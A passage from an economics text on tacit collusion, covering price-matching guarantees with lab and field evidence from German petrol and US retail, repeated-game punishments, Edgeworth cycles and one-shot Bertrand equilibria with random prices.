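A firm can also make its response automatic by promising customers to match any lower price. Suppose both firms list a price of 60 and make this promise. If one of them then lists 59, the other's customers can demand 59 as well and have no reason to leave. The firm that cut its price earns 799.50, the same as if its rival had matched at once. The rival does not have to notice the cut or even want to respond, because its customers can hold it to the promise.

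Customers then pay the lower of the two listed prices, as in the two-stage game, and the same argument applies. Both firms listing 40 is an equilibrium, but a firm loses nothing by listing 60, because if its rival stays at 40, the firm still keeps its own customers, who pay 40.

The economist Steven Salop is usually credited with this argument. *Practices That (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Coordination* (Salop, 1982) illustrates it with two sellers named after Ethyl and DuPont, suppliers of antiknock compounds for petrol that had faced a US Federal Trade Commission case. Each seller can charge a high or a low price. They earn 100 each if both charge the high price and 70 each if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 140 and the other loses 10, so each is tempted to charge the low price. But if both have promised to match the other's price, their prices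 can't differ. They can then earn only 100 each or 70 each, so both prefer the high price.

The promise to match also makes it safer to raise prices. Without it, if Ethyl raises its price first, it loses 10 while DuPont earns 140, so DuPont gains by delaying its own increase. With it, Ethyl's customers keep paying DuPont's lower price until DuPont raises it too, so Ethyl can go first without losing anything and DuPont has nothing to gain by waiting.

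Many supply contracts contain a weaker "meet or release" clause, which lets the seller either match a lower offer or allow the customer to buy elsewhere. Salop thinks these clauses work mainly by spreading information. A customer who wants to take a lower offer has to show it to its current supplier first, so the supplier learns of the discount and can respond before losing the sale. In the earlier calculation, the clause raises m but leaves the supplier free to decide whether to match.

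A promise to match rivals' prices can also force a firm to respond when it would otherwise choose not to. Suppose Ethyl has promised all its customers the lowest price it gives to any of them, and DuPont offers a discount to only a few of Ethyl's customers. Ethyl can match the discount only by cutting its price for everyone. In Salop's example, it earns 60 if it does that and 80 if it tolerates the discounts, so it tolerates them, and DuPont knows this. If Ethyl has also promised to match rivals' offers, it has to respond, and DuPont may decide not to offer the discounts.

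According to Salop, customers want promises that keep prices high because each customer values the protection against overpaying and ignores the small effect of its own contract on the price that everyone pays. Pollak (2017) reports in *Do Price-Matching Guarantees with Markups Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* that George Hay (1982) and several later legal scholars concluded that legislators should ban price-matching guarantees, or that antitrust authorities should at least watch markets where firms use them.

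### When a guarantee fails to stop undercutting

Morten Hviid and Greg Shaffer raised the most damaging objection in 1999. Customers have to take the time and trouble to notice the lower price, prove it and ask for the difference. Suppose they would give up 0.50 per unit to avoid the trouble of claiming. If both firms list 60 and one cuts to 59.60, the other's customers would save only 0.40 by claiming, so they buy from the cheaper firm instead. The firm that cut earns about 1,600 instead of 800, as it would if there were no guarantee. Its rival can do the same, so when the firms have equal costs, undercutting is profitable at any price above cost.

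The objection is strong because even a little effort in claiming the guarantee is enough to undermine it. When goods are identical, the guarantee has to deter even tiny price cuts, and nobody bothers to claim a match for so small a difference. The objection is weaker if customers also lose something by switching sellers, or if the seller applies the guarantee automatically.

Some firms promise to beat a rival's price instead of matching it. Hviid and Shaffer (1994) and Kenneth Corts (1995) showed that these promises can bring undercutting back, even though they sound like a harsher response to a price cut. Suppose one firm lists 60 and promises to match any lower listed price. The other lists 61 and promises to beat any lower listed price by 1. The second firm's customers pay 59, but the first firm doesn't have to match that because the second firm's listed price is above 60. The second firm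 therefore wins the whole market despite its higher listed price. Todd Kaplan pointed out in 2000 that this strategy fails if guarantees cover the prices customers pay after discounts. However, in a survey of more than 500 guarantees in newspapers, Maria Arbatskaya and colleagues found that most of the price-beating ones referred only to listed prices.

Guarantees can also raise prices without deterring rivals from cutting theirs. If only some customers compare prices, a shop can set a high list price for those who don't and let the others use the guarantee to get a lower one. Corts described this use of guarantees in 1996. The practice usually makes the uninformed customers worse off and the informed ones better off. A higher list price after a shop introduces a guarantee is therefore not enough to show tacit collusion, because the shop may simply be charging two prices.

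People in retailing tend to doubt the collusion theory altogether. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Competitive Price-Matching Guarantees* notes that stores typically adopt guarantees when competition gets tougher, often cut prices at the same time, and then earn less. Industry observers see a new guarantee as the start of a price war. This is a fair challenge to the simplest version of the theory, but the evidence is hard to interpret because stores that adopt a guarantee in response to tougher competition might have had even lower prices and profits without it.

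### A laboratory test

A laboratory experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides who has a guarantee. Pollak ran one with 180 students in Cologne. It tested a guarantee modelled on Shell's, which promised German drivers a price no more than 2 cents per litre above the cheapest nearby competitor's.

Two sellers with no costs stood at opposite ends of a road, with 100 computer-simulated customers spread along it. Each customer would pay up to 200, including travel to the seller, which cost 35 for the full length of the road. The first seller posted a price, and the second saw it and chose its own. In some sessions, a guarantee automatically reduced the first seller's price to the second seller's price plus a fixed markup.

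With a markup of 2, the second seller can undercut the first by at most 2, which would win it about 53 of the 100 customers. It gains little from a low price, so both sellers should charge close to the monopoly price. With a markup of 33, the second seller could take about 97 customers, so the first seller does better by posting a low price from the start. In theory, the dividing line between these two outcomes is a markup of about 28.

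| | No guarantee | Markup of 2 | Markup of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seller's price, predicted | 52.50 | 183.50 | 52.50 |
| First seller's price, average | 79.82 | 178.96 | 73.81 |
| Second seller's price, predicted | 43.75 | 181.50 | 43.75 |
| Second seller's price, average | 68.99 | 177.17 | 62.63 |

The guarantee with the small markup more than doubled prices, while the one with the large markup had no detectable effect. Without a guarantee, the first seller posted a price above 180 in 76 of 450 rounds, apparently hoping that the second would price high too. In 39 of those rounds, the second seller undercut the first so far that the first sold nothing. Such attempts became rarer over the 15 rounds, while prices under the small-markup guarantee rose slowly.

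Participants changed partners after every round, so fear that a particular partner would retaliate later can't easily explain the high prices. The guarantee also worked perfectly in the experiment, because the computer applied it at no cost to the customers and every customer knew both prices. The results therefore show that people understand the incentive under those conditions, but not how often guarantees work that well in practice.

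Earlier experiments that Pollak reviews mostly agree with the theory. When sellers choose their prices simultaneously and both promise to match each other's prices, they tend to settle on the most profitable equilibrium, provided their costs aren't too different. This supports the argument that they won't hold a lower price when a higher one is safe. Enrique Fatas and colleagues found no such effect when sellers promised to beat each other's prices.

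### Shell's guarantee in Germany

The real guarantee began on 27 May 2015. It applied to drivers who had registered for Shell's free customer card, and the till applied the reduction automatically, so they didn't have to claim it. Shell could do this because German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public database since 2013. The government set up the database to increase competition after the cartel office began to suspect tacit collusion among petrol retailers.

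Ralf Dewenter and Ulrich Schwalbe found in 2015 that Shell's own price rose by 2.4 to 2.8 cents per litre after it introduced a price-matching guarantee. Sascha Wilhelm (2016) put the increase after the guarantee at 1.68 cents. Dewenter and Schwalbe later developed a model of how neighbouring stations set prices in turn, which *Sequential price setting with price-matching guarantees* (Dewenter, Schwalbe and Trost, 2017) compares with the German data.

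Dewenter and Schwalbe found no significant effect for HEM, a smaller chain that had introduced a full matching guarantee two months before Shell. They suspected that claiming the lower price was too much trouble, as Hviid and Shaffer's argument would suggest. HEM's customers had to find a lower price with an app, generate a bar code and show it to the cashier within 30 minutes. Cabral, Duerr and colleagues consider this relatively easy in *Price Matching Guarantees and Collusion* (2021). HEM had only about 4 percent of the market, so its rivals may have had little reason to care about its guarantee.

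Cabral and colleagues studied what happened next. Before June 2015, German petrol prices started high in the morning, fell through the day and rose again in the evening. On 24 June, Aral, the other large chain, raised prices by 3 cents at 12:01 at 150 of its 254 stations in the study area. Within three hours, 168 of the 189 Shell stations had followed. Other branded stations joined over the following weeks, and then many unbranded ones did too. On days when a station made the midday increase, its price was about 1 cent higher on average for the rest of the day, a considerable amount in a business with thin margins.

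They argue that the guarantee matters more for getting rivals to follow a price rise than for stopping cuts from a high price. They model two stations that can charge 5 or 4. Suppose half of the customers are loyal to one station or the other, the other half buy wherever petrol is cheaper, and Shell's guarantee covers half of all customers. When Shell charges 5, a rival without the guarantee in place earns 6 by staying at 4 and 5 by following. With the guarantee, some of the bargain hunters stay at Shell and pay 4 there, so the rival's profit from staying at 4 drops to 5 and it loses nothing by following, even in the short run.

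If this is right, stations close to a Shell station should have been more likely to adopt the midday increase, because more of their potential customers would have had Shell's card. Cabral and colleagues found this in data from the Rhine-Ruhr region. A one-standard-deviation difference in distance to the nearest Shell station was associated with a 54 percent difference in the likelihood of following. Distance to the nearest station of Aral, which had no guarantee, had a weaker effect in the same direction.

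The comparison with Aral is the most convincing part of the study. A station has some reason to charge more when its neighbour does, so being near a chain that raises its prices would matter even without a guarantee. Shell stations had a larger effect than Aral stations, which suggests that the guarantee added to it. But Aral raised its prices first, without a guarantee, and Shell chose which competitors its guarantee covered. The researchers corrected for that choice statistically, but they had no local figures for card membership and used distance instead. The evidence makes it likely that the guarantee helped the price increase spread, but less certain that the increase would have failed without it.

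### Evidence from shops

Older evidence from American supermarkets supports the same conclusion. James Hess and Eitan Gerstner studied five chains in North Carolina in the 1980s. After one chain promised to match prices on certain goods, the others adopted similar guarantees. The prices of the covered goods rose relative to the prices of other goods, and the price differences between the chains almost disappeared.

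Zhuo (2017), in *Do Low-Price Guarantees Guarantee Low Prices?*, used online price trackers to follow a wide range of goods on Amazon before and after two large store chains, Target and Best Buy, promised to match Amazon's prices. Amazon had made no such promise itself, but its prices rose by 6 percent, according to Cabral and colleagues. The theory predicts this rise, since Amazon had less to gain from undercutting stores that would match its prices.

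*Price matching in online retail* (Bottasso, Robbiano and Marocco, 2025) found a different pattern at NewEgg, an American electronics retailer. NewEgg charged 4.7 percent more for a product while it was under the guarantee and for up to five days afterwards, but a competitor without a guarantee did not change its prices. The increase was concentrated among expensive, visible and highly rated products. If the guarantee had discouraged the competitor from undercutting, the competitor's prices should have risen too. NewEgg may instead have been charging more to customers who did not check other sellers' prices, or relying on the guarantee to reassure customers. In the model in *Price-Matching Guarantees in the Age of Algorithms* (Robbiano, 2025), guarantees support tacit collusion between sellers with equal costs and price discrimination between sellers whose costs differ.

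Large American retailers now seem less interested in promising to match rivals' prices. RetailWire's *Are Price-Matching Policies Becoming a Thing of the Past?* (2025) reports that Target stopped matching Amazon's and Walmart's prices on 28 July 2025, and Modern Retail's *‘It wasn’t really necessary’* (2025) describes a decline in price matching at mass-market chains over the past decade. A chain probably wouldn't drop its guarantee if it believed the guarantee was keeping rivals' prices up, unless it expected those prices to stay up anyway. They might stay up if rivals' software now responds quickly to a price cut without any promise to customers.

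## Repeated price setting and the threat of later punishment

Even if a rival has made no promise about its prices and cannot respond to a price cut before customers buy, it can still respond the next month. When the same firms set prices every month, a firm that cuts its price today may earn less later, so whether the cut is profitable depends on how the immediate gain compares with the later loss.

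Suppose n firms with identical goods choose prices simultaneously in every period and see each other's prices afterwards. Each firm follows a trigger strategy. It charges 60 until any firm charges a different price, then charges the competitive price of 20 forever. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, analysed punishments of this kind, in which firms return to the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game.

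If the firms earn a total profit of Π in each period, a firm that keeps to the price earns Π/n every time. With a discount factor of δ, this stream is worth (Π/n)/(1 − δ) today. A firm that undercuts slightly earns almost Π once and nothing afterwards. The cut does not pay if (Π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ Π, that is if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The discount factor δ must be at least 0.5 with two firms, 0.8 with five and 0.9 with ten. With two firms and a δ of 0.9, keeping to 60 is worth 8,000 to a firm and cutting to 59 is worth 1,599. The condition does not depend on Π, so firms patient enough to sustain 60 can also sustain 25, or any price between 20 and 60. The thresholds are the same for m, the probability that rivals respond before customers buy, because certain punishment one period later deters a firm as much as immediate punishment with probability δ.

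The threat is credible because charging 20 is the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. But it works only if the firms don't know when their competition will end. If they know that December is the last month, they will charge 20 in December whatever happened before. A cut in November then goes unpunished, so they charge 20 in November too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, traces this backward argument to Reinhard Selten's chain-store paradox of 1978, about a shop that wants to deter entrants by fighting the first few. When the end is uncertain, δ also reflects the chance that there will be a next period.

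### What the folk theorem leaves open

The result for trigger strategies is a special case of the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew versions of it before anyone published a proof. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a strong version in 1986. It starts from the lowest profit to which a firm's rivals can hold it when the firm makes its best reply to what they do. If the players are patient enough, any feasible combination of average profits that gives each of them more than this minimum is the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium. (With three or more players, the theorem needs a further technical condition.)

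In the identical-goods example the minimum is zero. Two very patient firms could therefore earn 800 each, or 1,500 and 100, or 5 each. Charging 20 forever is also an equilibrium. The theorem shows that patient firms can keep prices high without an agreement, but not that they are likely to, or how they would settle on one price among so many.

The simple model also makes collusion look too easy. The MIT economist Glenn Ellison said in a 2022 lecture that 0.99 is a reasonable discount factor for a month or less. By the formula, 100 firms that take a month to notice a price cut could sustain the monopoly price. Ellison doubts that this typically happens, and takes this as a sign that the model leaves out whatever makes collusion hard.

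### Matching compared with harsher punishment

When goods differ, a firm gains less by undercutting, but it also loses less when its rivals return to the Nash price. In the differentiated-goods example, two firms charging 6 earn 36 each. A firm that cuts its price to 4.5 earns 40.5 for one period and then 32 in every later period, when both charge the Nash price of 4. The cut is unprofitable if 36 ≥ 40.5(1 − δ) + 32δ, which requires δ to be at least 0.53. Less patient firms can still keep prices above 4. With a δ of 0.3, the same threat supports prices up to about 5.10, whereas two firms with identical goods and the same δ could not sustain any price above 20.

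A shorter punishment can deter more if it is harsher. Suppose that after any cut both firms charge 2 for one period and then return to 6, but repeat the low price if either fails to charge it. At 2, each firm earns 20. A firm that cuts from 6 gains 4.5 and loses 16 one period later, so it won't cut if δ is at least 0.28. A firm that refuses to charge 2 during the punishment can earn 24.5 by charging 3.5, so it also gains 4.5 and loses 16 one period later. The same discount factor is therefore enough to make both firms carry out the punishment. Dilip Abreu developed the theory of such optimal punishments in the 1980s. They offer no advantage when two firms sell identical goods, because returning to a price of 20 already leaves a price-cutter with no profit, and no credible punishment can leave it with less.

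Matching, where the rival charges the same reduced price from the next period on, is a much milder punishment. With identical goods, a firm that prices just below 60 earns nearly 1,600 in the first period and nearly 800 in each later one. The cut nearly doubles its profit for one period and barely reduces it afterward, so the firm will cut however patient it is.

With differentiated goods, a small cut again gains the firm 3p − 12 per unit at first, but now costs it 12 − 2p in every later period. The cut does not pay as long as (1 − δ)(3p − 12) ≤ δ(12 − 2p), which simplifies to

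p ≤ 12/(3 − δ),

or a/(2b − d − δ·d) in general form. Matching one period late therefore sustains any price from 4 up to about 5.71 when δ is 0.9. This is the formula for the price under a conjecture, with δ in place of v. Here, though, the rival has a later move, so a firm that expects it to follow is right.

| Response to a cut, differentiated goods | Highest price, δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
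|---|---|---|---|
| Matching from the next period | 4.44 | 4.80 | 5.71 |
| Nash price of 4 forever | 5.10 | 5.88 | 6 |
| Price of 2 for one period, then back | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Matching never quite supports a price of 6. If both firms charge 6 and one cuts to 5.90, it gains 0.58 in the first period and loses only 0.01 in each period after the other matches the cut, because joint profit hardly changes near its peak. Lu and Wright (2010), in *Tacit collusion with price-matching punishments*, found more generally that when firms match the lowest price of the previous period, the highest price they can sustain is always below the monopoly price. Garrod (2012), in *Collusive Price Rigidity under Price-Matching Punishments*, extended their model and confirmed that matching supports no collusion when the goods are identical.

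Firms may choose a mild punishment even when a harsher one is available. Garrod cites Margaret Slade's studies of petrol stations in Vancouver, which fought a price war in 1983. The stations largely matched each other's cuts with a lag, and strategies in which small cuts bring small punishments fitted Slade's estimates somewhat better than a full return to Nash prices did. Before and after the war, prices were uniform and stable. A mild response is attractive to a manager who isn't sure why a rival cut its price, although the model contains no such uncertainty.

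Matching can also explain why prices sometimes stay the same when costs change, which the theory of the kinked demand curve had tried to explain with firms' beliefs alone. Suppose δ is 0.9, both firms charge 5.71, and their unit cost rises from 0 to 0.20 for one month. Both would like to charge more that month, say 5.80. But they can't sustain the higher price, because a firm that stays at 5.71 wins customers that month and loses nothing later, since both will charge 5.71 the next month anyway. Garrod shows that if costs alternate at random between two levels that are close enough together, the best price the firms can sustain is the same at both.

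### Taking turns

In these models the firms set their prices simultaneously each period. Two petrol stations facing each other across a street are more likely to take turns, each changing its price after seeing the other's. Maskin and Tirole (1988), in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II*, modelled this by letting two firms with identical goods move alternately, each keeping its price for two periods. A firm's choice may depend only on its rival's current price. This excludes trigger strategies, since a firm cannot punish its rival for a price the rival no longer charges.

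Their example has seven possible prices, numbered here from 0 to 6, and no costs. The whole market yields a profit of 0, 5, 8, 9, 8, 5 and 0 at these prices, in suitable units, so the monopoly price is 3. The same market has at least two equilibria when the firms are patient:

| Rival's current price | Reply in the stable equilibrium | Reply in the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
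| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 or 3, at random | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 or 5, at random |

In the stable equilibrium, both firms charge 3 and earn 4.5 each per period. If one of them cuts to 2, it earns 8 that period, but its rival then cuts to 1 and takes the whole market. The first firm can end the price war by returning to 3, but it earns nothing for one more period while the rival is still at 1. It therefore earns 8 over three periods instead of 13.5. A firm that raises its price to 4 loses all its customers, because the rival stays at 3. This is the kinked demand curve again, except that the rival more than matches a cut because that is its most profitable reply.

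At a price of 1, each firm would prefer the other to raise its price first, so they randomise. A very patient firm stays at 1 with a probability of about 43 percent and otherwise returns to 3. The price war has to last long enough to deter cuts, but if it cost too much, the rival would return to 3 immediately and the threat of a war would not prevent cuts.

In the other equilibrium the price never settles. The firms undercut each other one step at a time until they reach 0, wait there until one of them jumps to 5, and then start undercutting again. Maskin and Tirole call this an Edgeworth cycle, after Francis Edgeworth, who described such price movements in 1925. A firm at 3 expects its rival to undercut it whatever it does, so it undercuts first. The rival's expected response therefore encourages price cuts, whereas in the stable equilibrium it deters them. Even so, very patient firms together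 earn an average of about 4.67 per period, slightly more than half the monopoly profit of 9, and Maskin and Tirole prove that such firms earn at least half in any symmetric cycle.

Permanent pricing at cost is not an equilibrium of this model. In the same example from Ellison, if both firms charge 0, one of them can raise its price to 4 at no loss, since it was earning nothing. Its rival, knowing that the first firm must stay at 4 for another period, does better to charge 3 than to stay at 0. The first firm can then undercut 3 and make a profit.

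The model does not predict whether a market will have stable prices or cycles. In *Edgeworth Cycles and Focal Prices*, Noel (2004) searched for equilibria by computer and found cycles in many settings beyond the original one, including markets with three firms, differentiated goods or limited capacity. Apparent cycles in retail petrol markets prompted that work. The German petrol prices that fell through the day and jumped in the evening follow a similar pattern.

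### Cuts that rivals cannot see

Rivals must also notice a price cut before they can punish it. Petrol stations display their prices, but a supplier of office computers may give one customer a private discount. In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter worked out what firms can do when they see only their own results. Ellison presents a simpler version from Jean Tirole's textbook.

Two firms sell identical goods. In each period there is a probability α that no customer appears. A firm that sells nothing can't tell whether this has happened or its rival has secretly undercut it. If the firms never react to a period without sales, each can undercut the other safely. They therefore have to react, even though most or all of these periods will be innocent. Suppose they charge 60 until one of them sells nothing, then charge 20 for T periods, and then return to 60. A secret cut does not pay if

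2(1 − α)δ − (1 − 2α)δ^(T+1) ≥ 1.

If α is 0.1 and δ is 0.9, a price war of two periods is long enough to deter cheating. If α is 0.3, the war has to last four periods. If α is above about 0.44, no price war is long enough, because the firms would spend so much time in price wars anyway that they would have little to lose by cheating.

The price wars happen even though no firm cheats. With an α of 0.1, the firms charge 60 for an average of ten periods before a customer fails to appear, and then fight a price war for two. This costs them about 15 percent of what they would earn if they could see each other's prices. In Green and Porter's own model, firms choose outputs and start a war when the market price falls below some level, but the conclusion is the same. The price collapses help sustain collusion, although an outsider who sees prices collapse and recover might think it has failed.

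This makes the theory hard to test. Porter re-examined an American railway cartel of the 1880s and argued that the theory fits it, but Ellison considers it an open question whether cheating or weak demand set off its price wars. In a model of firms with limited capacity, Garrod and Olczak found that price wars are necessary only if demand fluctuates enough, because when demand is steadier, a firm can tell from public information whether someone has cheated.

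### Markets where the threat is stronger or weaker

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2007), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, reviewed the market features that affect collusion, with European merger policy in mind. Most of these features change how a firm's one-period gain from cutting its price compares with its later loss. The calculations start from two firms with identical goods and trigger strategies, where collusion requires a δ of at least 0.5, and change one feature at a time.

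| Change to the market | δ must be at least | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Firms set prices only every T periods | (1/2)^(1/T) | T = 3: 0.79 |
| In each period, an outsider enters with probability μ, sells at cost and leaves | 1/(2 − μ) | μ = 0.2: 0.56 |
| In each period, an innovation ends both firms' business with probability ρ | 1/(2(1 − ρ)) | ρ = 0.2: 0.63 |
| Demand grows at rate g | 1/(2(1 + g)) | g = 5 percent: 0.48 |
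| Demand is randomly a fraction ε above or below average | (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) | ε = 0.5: 0.60 |

The first row covers slow detection as well as infrequent pricing. The American government has deliberately made pricing less frequent by buying vaccines in bulk, which makes each contract larger and delays the next one. Ellison gives the example of fighter jets ordered once every 15 years. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, profits from the next order are worth only 0.46 times as much as the same profits today, too little to stop even two firms from undercutting each other.

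Growth helps only if it doesn't attract new competitors, and it often does attract them. Fluctuating demand makes collusion harder because a firm gains most by cheating in a boom, when its current sales are large compared with the future sales it puts at risk. In a 1986 paper, Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner argued that firms would then lower their price in booms to reduce the temptation to cheat. Suppose that demand in the identical-goods example is 50 percent above or below its average with equal probability, and that δ is 0.55. The firms can sustain a price of 60 when demand is low, but only about 32 when it is high.

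Differences between firms usually hinder collusion. A firm with lower costs gains more from undercutting and is hurt less by a price war. Ivaldi and colleagues note that giving this firm a larger market share helps, but leaves the other firm with less reason to cooperate. They find the effect of product differentiation ambiguous, since it reduces both the gain from a price cut and the harm from a price war. In the two examples here, these effects nearly cancel, with thresholds of 0.50 and 0.53.

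### Whether firms would really carry out the punishment

A price war hurts the firms that wage it as well as the one that provoked it. After a cut, all the firms would be better off ignoring it and returning to a price of 60. If a firm expects its rivals to see this, the threat of a war will not stop it from cutting, and the high price cannot last. This objection applies even when the punishment is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because subgame perfection requires only that no firm would gain by abandoning the punishment alone, and here the firms abandon it together.

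The problem is especially awkward when price cuts are secret. Firms would start to cheat if they forgave every period without sales. Yet in Green and Porter's equilibrium, everyone knows when a price war begins that nobody has cheated, so forgiveness looks both harmless and profitable. As Ellison puts it, firms have to commit to the wars, and the model does not explain how they could.

The threat of a price war is somewhat more credible when firms collude tacitly, because they don't talk and so can't easily agree to call the war off. A firm could try to end it by raising its own price, but it would lose sales while it waited for the others to follow.

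A better answer is a punishment that the injured firm wants to carry out. In the differentiated-goods example, suppose firm A cuts its price from 6 to 4.5. In the next period A charges 6 while B charges 4.5, and then both return to 6. B earns 40.5 during the punishment, so it would refuse to skip it. A earns only 27. It could earn about 34 by charging its best price against 4.5, but it would then face the punishment a period later, so it accepts the punishment if δ is at least 0.78. Trigger strategies require only 0.53. The firms must also know who made the cut. Fudenberg, David Levine and Maskin developed a related idea for markets where firms get some evidence about who cheated. The firms can then shift sales away from the suspect and avoid a wasteful price war.

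Maskin and Tirole ask which equilibria of their alternating-move model would survive if firms could always switch together to another they preferred. When the firms are patient, only one symmetric equilibrium survives, the one with a kink at the monopoly price. Renegotiation therefore helps to select the monopoly price in this model, although it undermines trigger strategies.

### Getting up to a high price

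All these equilibria assume that each firm already knows what the others will do, including the price they will charge. Firms that have never communicated may not know this. In *A theory of collusion with partial mutual understanding*, Harrington (2017) models firms that share only the belief that the others will at least match any price rise, up to some ceiling, and that everyone will return to the Nash price forever if a firm fails to match one. The firms share no belief about who will raise the price first, when, or by how much.

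Such a belief could come from public remarks. Harrington mentions the head of the truck rental company U-Haul, who told analysts on a conference call that a rival's undercutting made no sense and proposed that the industry follow a price leader. The US Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude.

Suppose that both firms in the differentiated-goods example charge 4 and have a discount factor δ of 0.9. If one raises its price to 5, it earns 30 instead of 32 until the other follows, after which both earn 35. The first firm loses 2 once and gains 3 in every later period, so the rise is profitable. A rise from 5.71 to 6 is not, because the firm loses about 1.6 in the first period and gains only about 0.08 in each later one. Rises stop being profitable at 12/(3 − δ), or 5.71, the same price at which matching stops deterring cuts. Trigger strategies could sustain a price of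 6 at this discount factor, but neither firm would lead a rise to that level.

A firm might raise its price above 5.71 if it expected a rival to respond with a still larger increase. Harrington rules this out by working down from the ceiling. No firm will lead a rise to the ceiling, because the others can match it but will not exceed it. Every firm knows this, so the next price down becomes the effective ceiling, and the same argument repeats until the ceiling has fallen to about 5.71.

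The shared belief does not guarantee that prices will rise. Each firm may keep its price at 4 because it expects the other to raise first. Harrington therefore assumes that firms start by giving some probability to every price path consistent with the belief, and then learn from the prices they observe. A firm that waits long enough becomes convinced that the other will not go first, and raises its own price. Under this assumption, the price almost surely ends up close to 5.71, though the theorem sets no limit on how long this takes.

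The limit on the price is then the cost of being the first to raise it, rather than the difficulty of stopping firms from undercutting a high price, as in the usual theory. Harrington cites a study of Quebec City, where a petrol station charging more than 2 cents above the lowest price in town lost between 35 and 50 percent of its daily sales. In Perth, Australia, Shell led more than 85 percent of price rises until a new law made stations keep each day's price for 24 hours. Once rivals could no longer follow within hours, the three largest chains shared the task of leading price rises much more evenly.

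US airlines found a way to propose fare increases without losing sales to rivals. An airline would announce a higher fare that applied only from a future date, and withdraw it if the others did not announce the same. The US Department of Justice obtained a court settlement that barred most of these announcements for ten years.

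## High prices in a game played once without any expected response

In the repeated game, firms keep their price at 60 because each expects a cut to reduce its later profits. But prices well above cost don't prove that firms expect their rivals to respond to a cut. With some kinds of demand and cost, a high price is a Nash equilibrium of a game that the firms play only once, each taking the others' prices as given.

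### Random prices when monopoly profit has no limit

The undercutting argument in the identical-goods example applies to firms that each pick a definite price. A firm may instead use a mixed strategy, drawing its price at random from a distribution, so that its rival knows the odds of each price but not which one it will charge. *A folk theorem for one-shot Bertrand games* (Baye and Morgan, 1999) showed that firms selling identical goods can then earn any positive profit in equilibrium, provided there is no limit to what a monopolist could earn.

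Kaplan and Wettstein (2000), in *The possibility of mixed-strategy equilibria*, give a formula for the distribution. Let π(p) be the profit of a firm that serves the whole market at a price of p, and suppose that π(p) keeps rising without limit as p rises. To earn an expected profit of K each, two firms draw their prices so that the probability of a price no higher than p is

F(p) = 1 − K/π(p),

starting from the price at which π(p) = K. A firm that charges p makes a sale only if its rival charges more, which happens with probability K/π(p). Its expected profit is therefore π(p) × K/π(p) = K at every price in the distribution.

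For example, let each unit cost 20 and let buyers want 100/√p units in total, so that demand falls slowly as the price rises. Two firms can earn 100 each by drawing prices from 25 upwards:

| Price | Profit if the firm wins the market | Chance that the rival charges more | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 31.17 | 200 | 1/2 | 100 |
| 100 | 800 | 1/8 | 100 |
| 400 | 1,900 | 1/19 | 100 |

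A firm that charged less than 25 would be sure to win but would earn less than 100, so neither firm has a better choice. If the lowest price were 100 instead of 25, each firm would earn 800 by the same formula. Baye and Morgan call their result a folk theorem because almost any profit is possible, as in the repeated game, although here neither firm can punish the other.

The construction fails if monopoly profit has a maximum. When demand is 100 − p, a single seller can earn at most 1,600, by charging 60. If the firms tried to earn 100 each, a firm charging 60 would need its rival to charge more than 60 one time in sixteen. But the rival would earn less than 100 at any price above 60. At 70, for example, a firm that wins the market earns only 1,500, so it would need the other firm to charge more than 70 one time in fifteen, which is impossible if the other firm charges more than 60 only one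 time in sixteen. The firms could instead charge exactly 60 one time in sixteen, but a firm charging 60 would then sell only when its rival also charged 60, and would earn 50 on average because they would split the market. It would earn more just below 60, and the same problem would arise at the next highest price. When profit is unlimited, there is no highest price, and a rare sale at an enormous price makes up for the times the firm sells nothing.

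Harrington proved in 1989 that identical firms with a constant unit cost and bounded revenue have no equilibrium with prices above cost, even if they can randomise. Kaplan and Wettstein showed that such equilibria exist if and only if total revenue grows without limit as the price rises. They add that "in any conceivable market, the revenue function is bounded". A monopolist facing the demand in the example could earn as much as it liked by selling almost nothing. The folk theorem therefore matters more for economic models than for real markets, because economists sometimes use demand curves with unbounded revenue for convenience.

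Coordinating the random prices doesn't help either. In *Correlated equilibria in homogenous good Bertrand competition*, Jann and Schottmüller (2014) consider a device that privately recommends a price to each firm and can link the two recommendations. In many games, players can earn more by following such a device. Here, if monopoly profit is bounded, the firms will follow it only if it tells them to charge cost. Suppose, for example, that costs are zero, the device treats the firms alike, and its highest recommendation is 100. A firm told to charge between 75 and 100 could charge 75 instead. If its rival's recommendation is in the same range but higher, the firm would have made the sales anyway and gives up at most 25 per unit. If the rival's is in the range but lower, which is equally likely, the firm gains 75 per unit on sales it would have lost.

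### When firms don't know their rivals

With ordinary demand, firms can still expect a profit if they are unsure whether their rivals are active in the market, as in *Bertrand Competition Under Uncertainty*. In the identical-goods example, each of two firms thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is alone. A firm that charges 60 earns 1,600 if it is alone, or 160 on average, so it won't choose a price that earns less than 160 on average. In equilibrium both firms draw their prices at random between about 22 and 60, and each expects to earn exactly 160.

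Uncertainty about rivals' costs has a similar effect. Suppose a buyer wants one unit and will pay up to 40. Each firm knows its own cost, but only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 40. In equilibrium, each firm charges the price halfway between its own cost and 40. A firm with a cost of 20 charges 30, which is certain to win the sale and earns it 10. At 32 it would make 12 on a sale but lose one sale in five, so it would earn only 9.60 on average. The firm considers what its rival may already have charged, but expects no reaction to its own price.

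### Rising costs and the duty to serve everyone

In the examples so far, each extra unit costs a firm the same as the one before. If each extra unit costs more than the last, winning the whole market may be bad for a firm. *On the existence of pure strategy Bertrand equilibrium* (Dastidar, 1995) showed that identical firms whose marginal cost rises with output always have more than one equilibrium price, as long as each firm must supply everyone who wants to buy from it.

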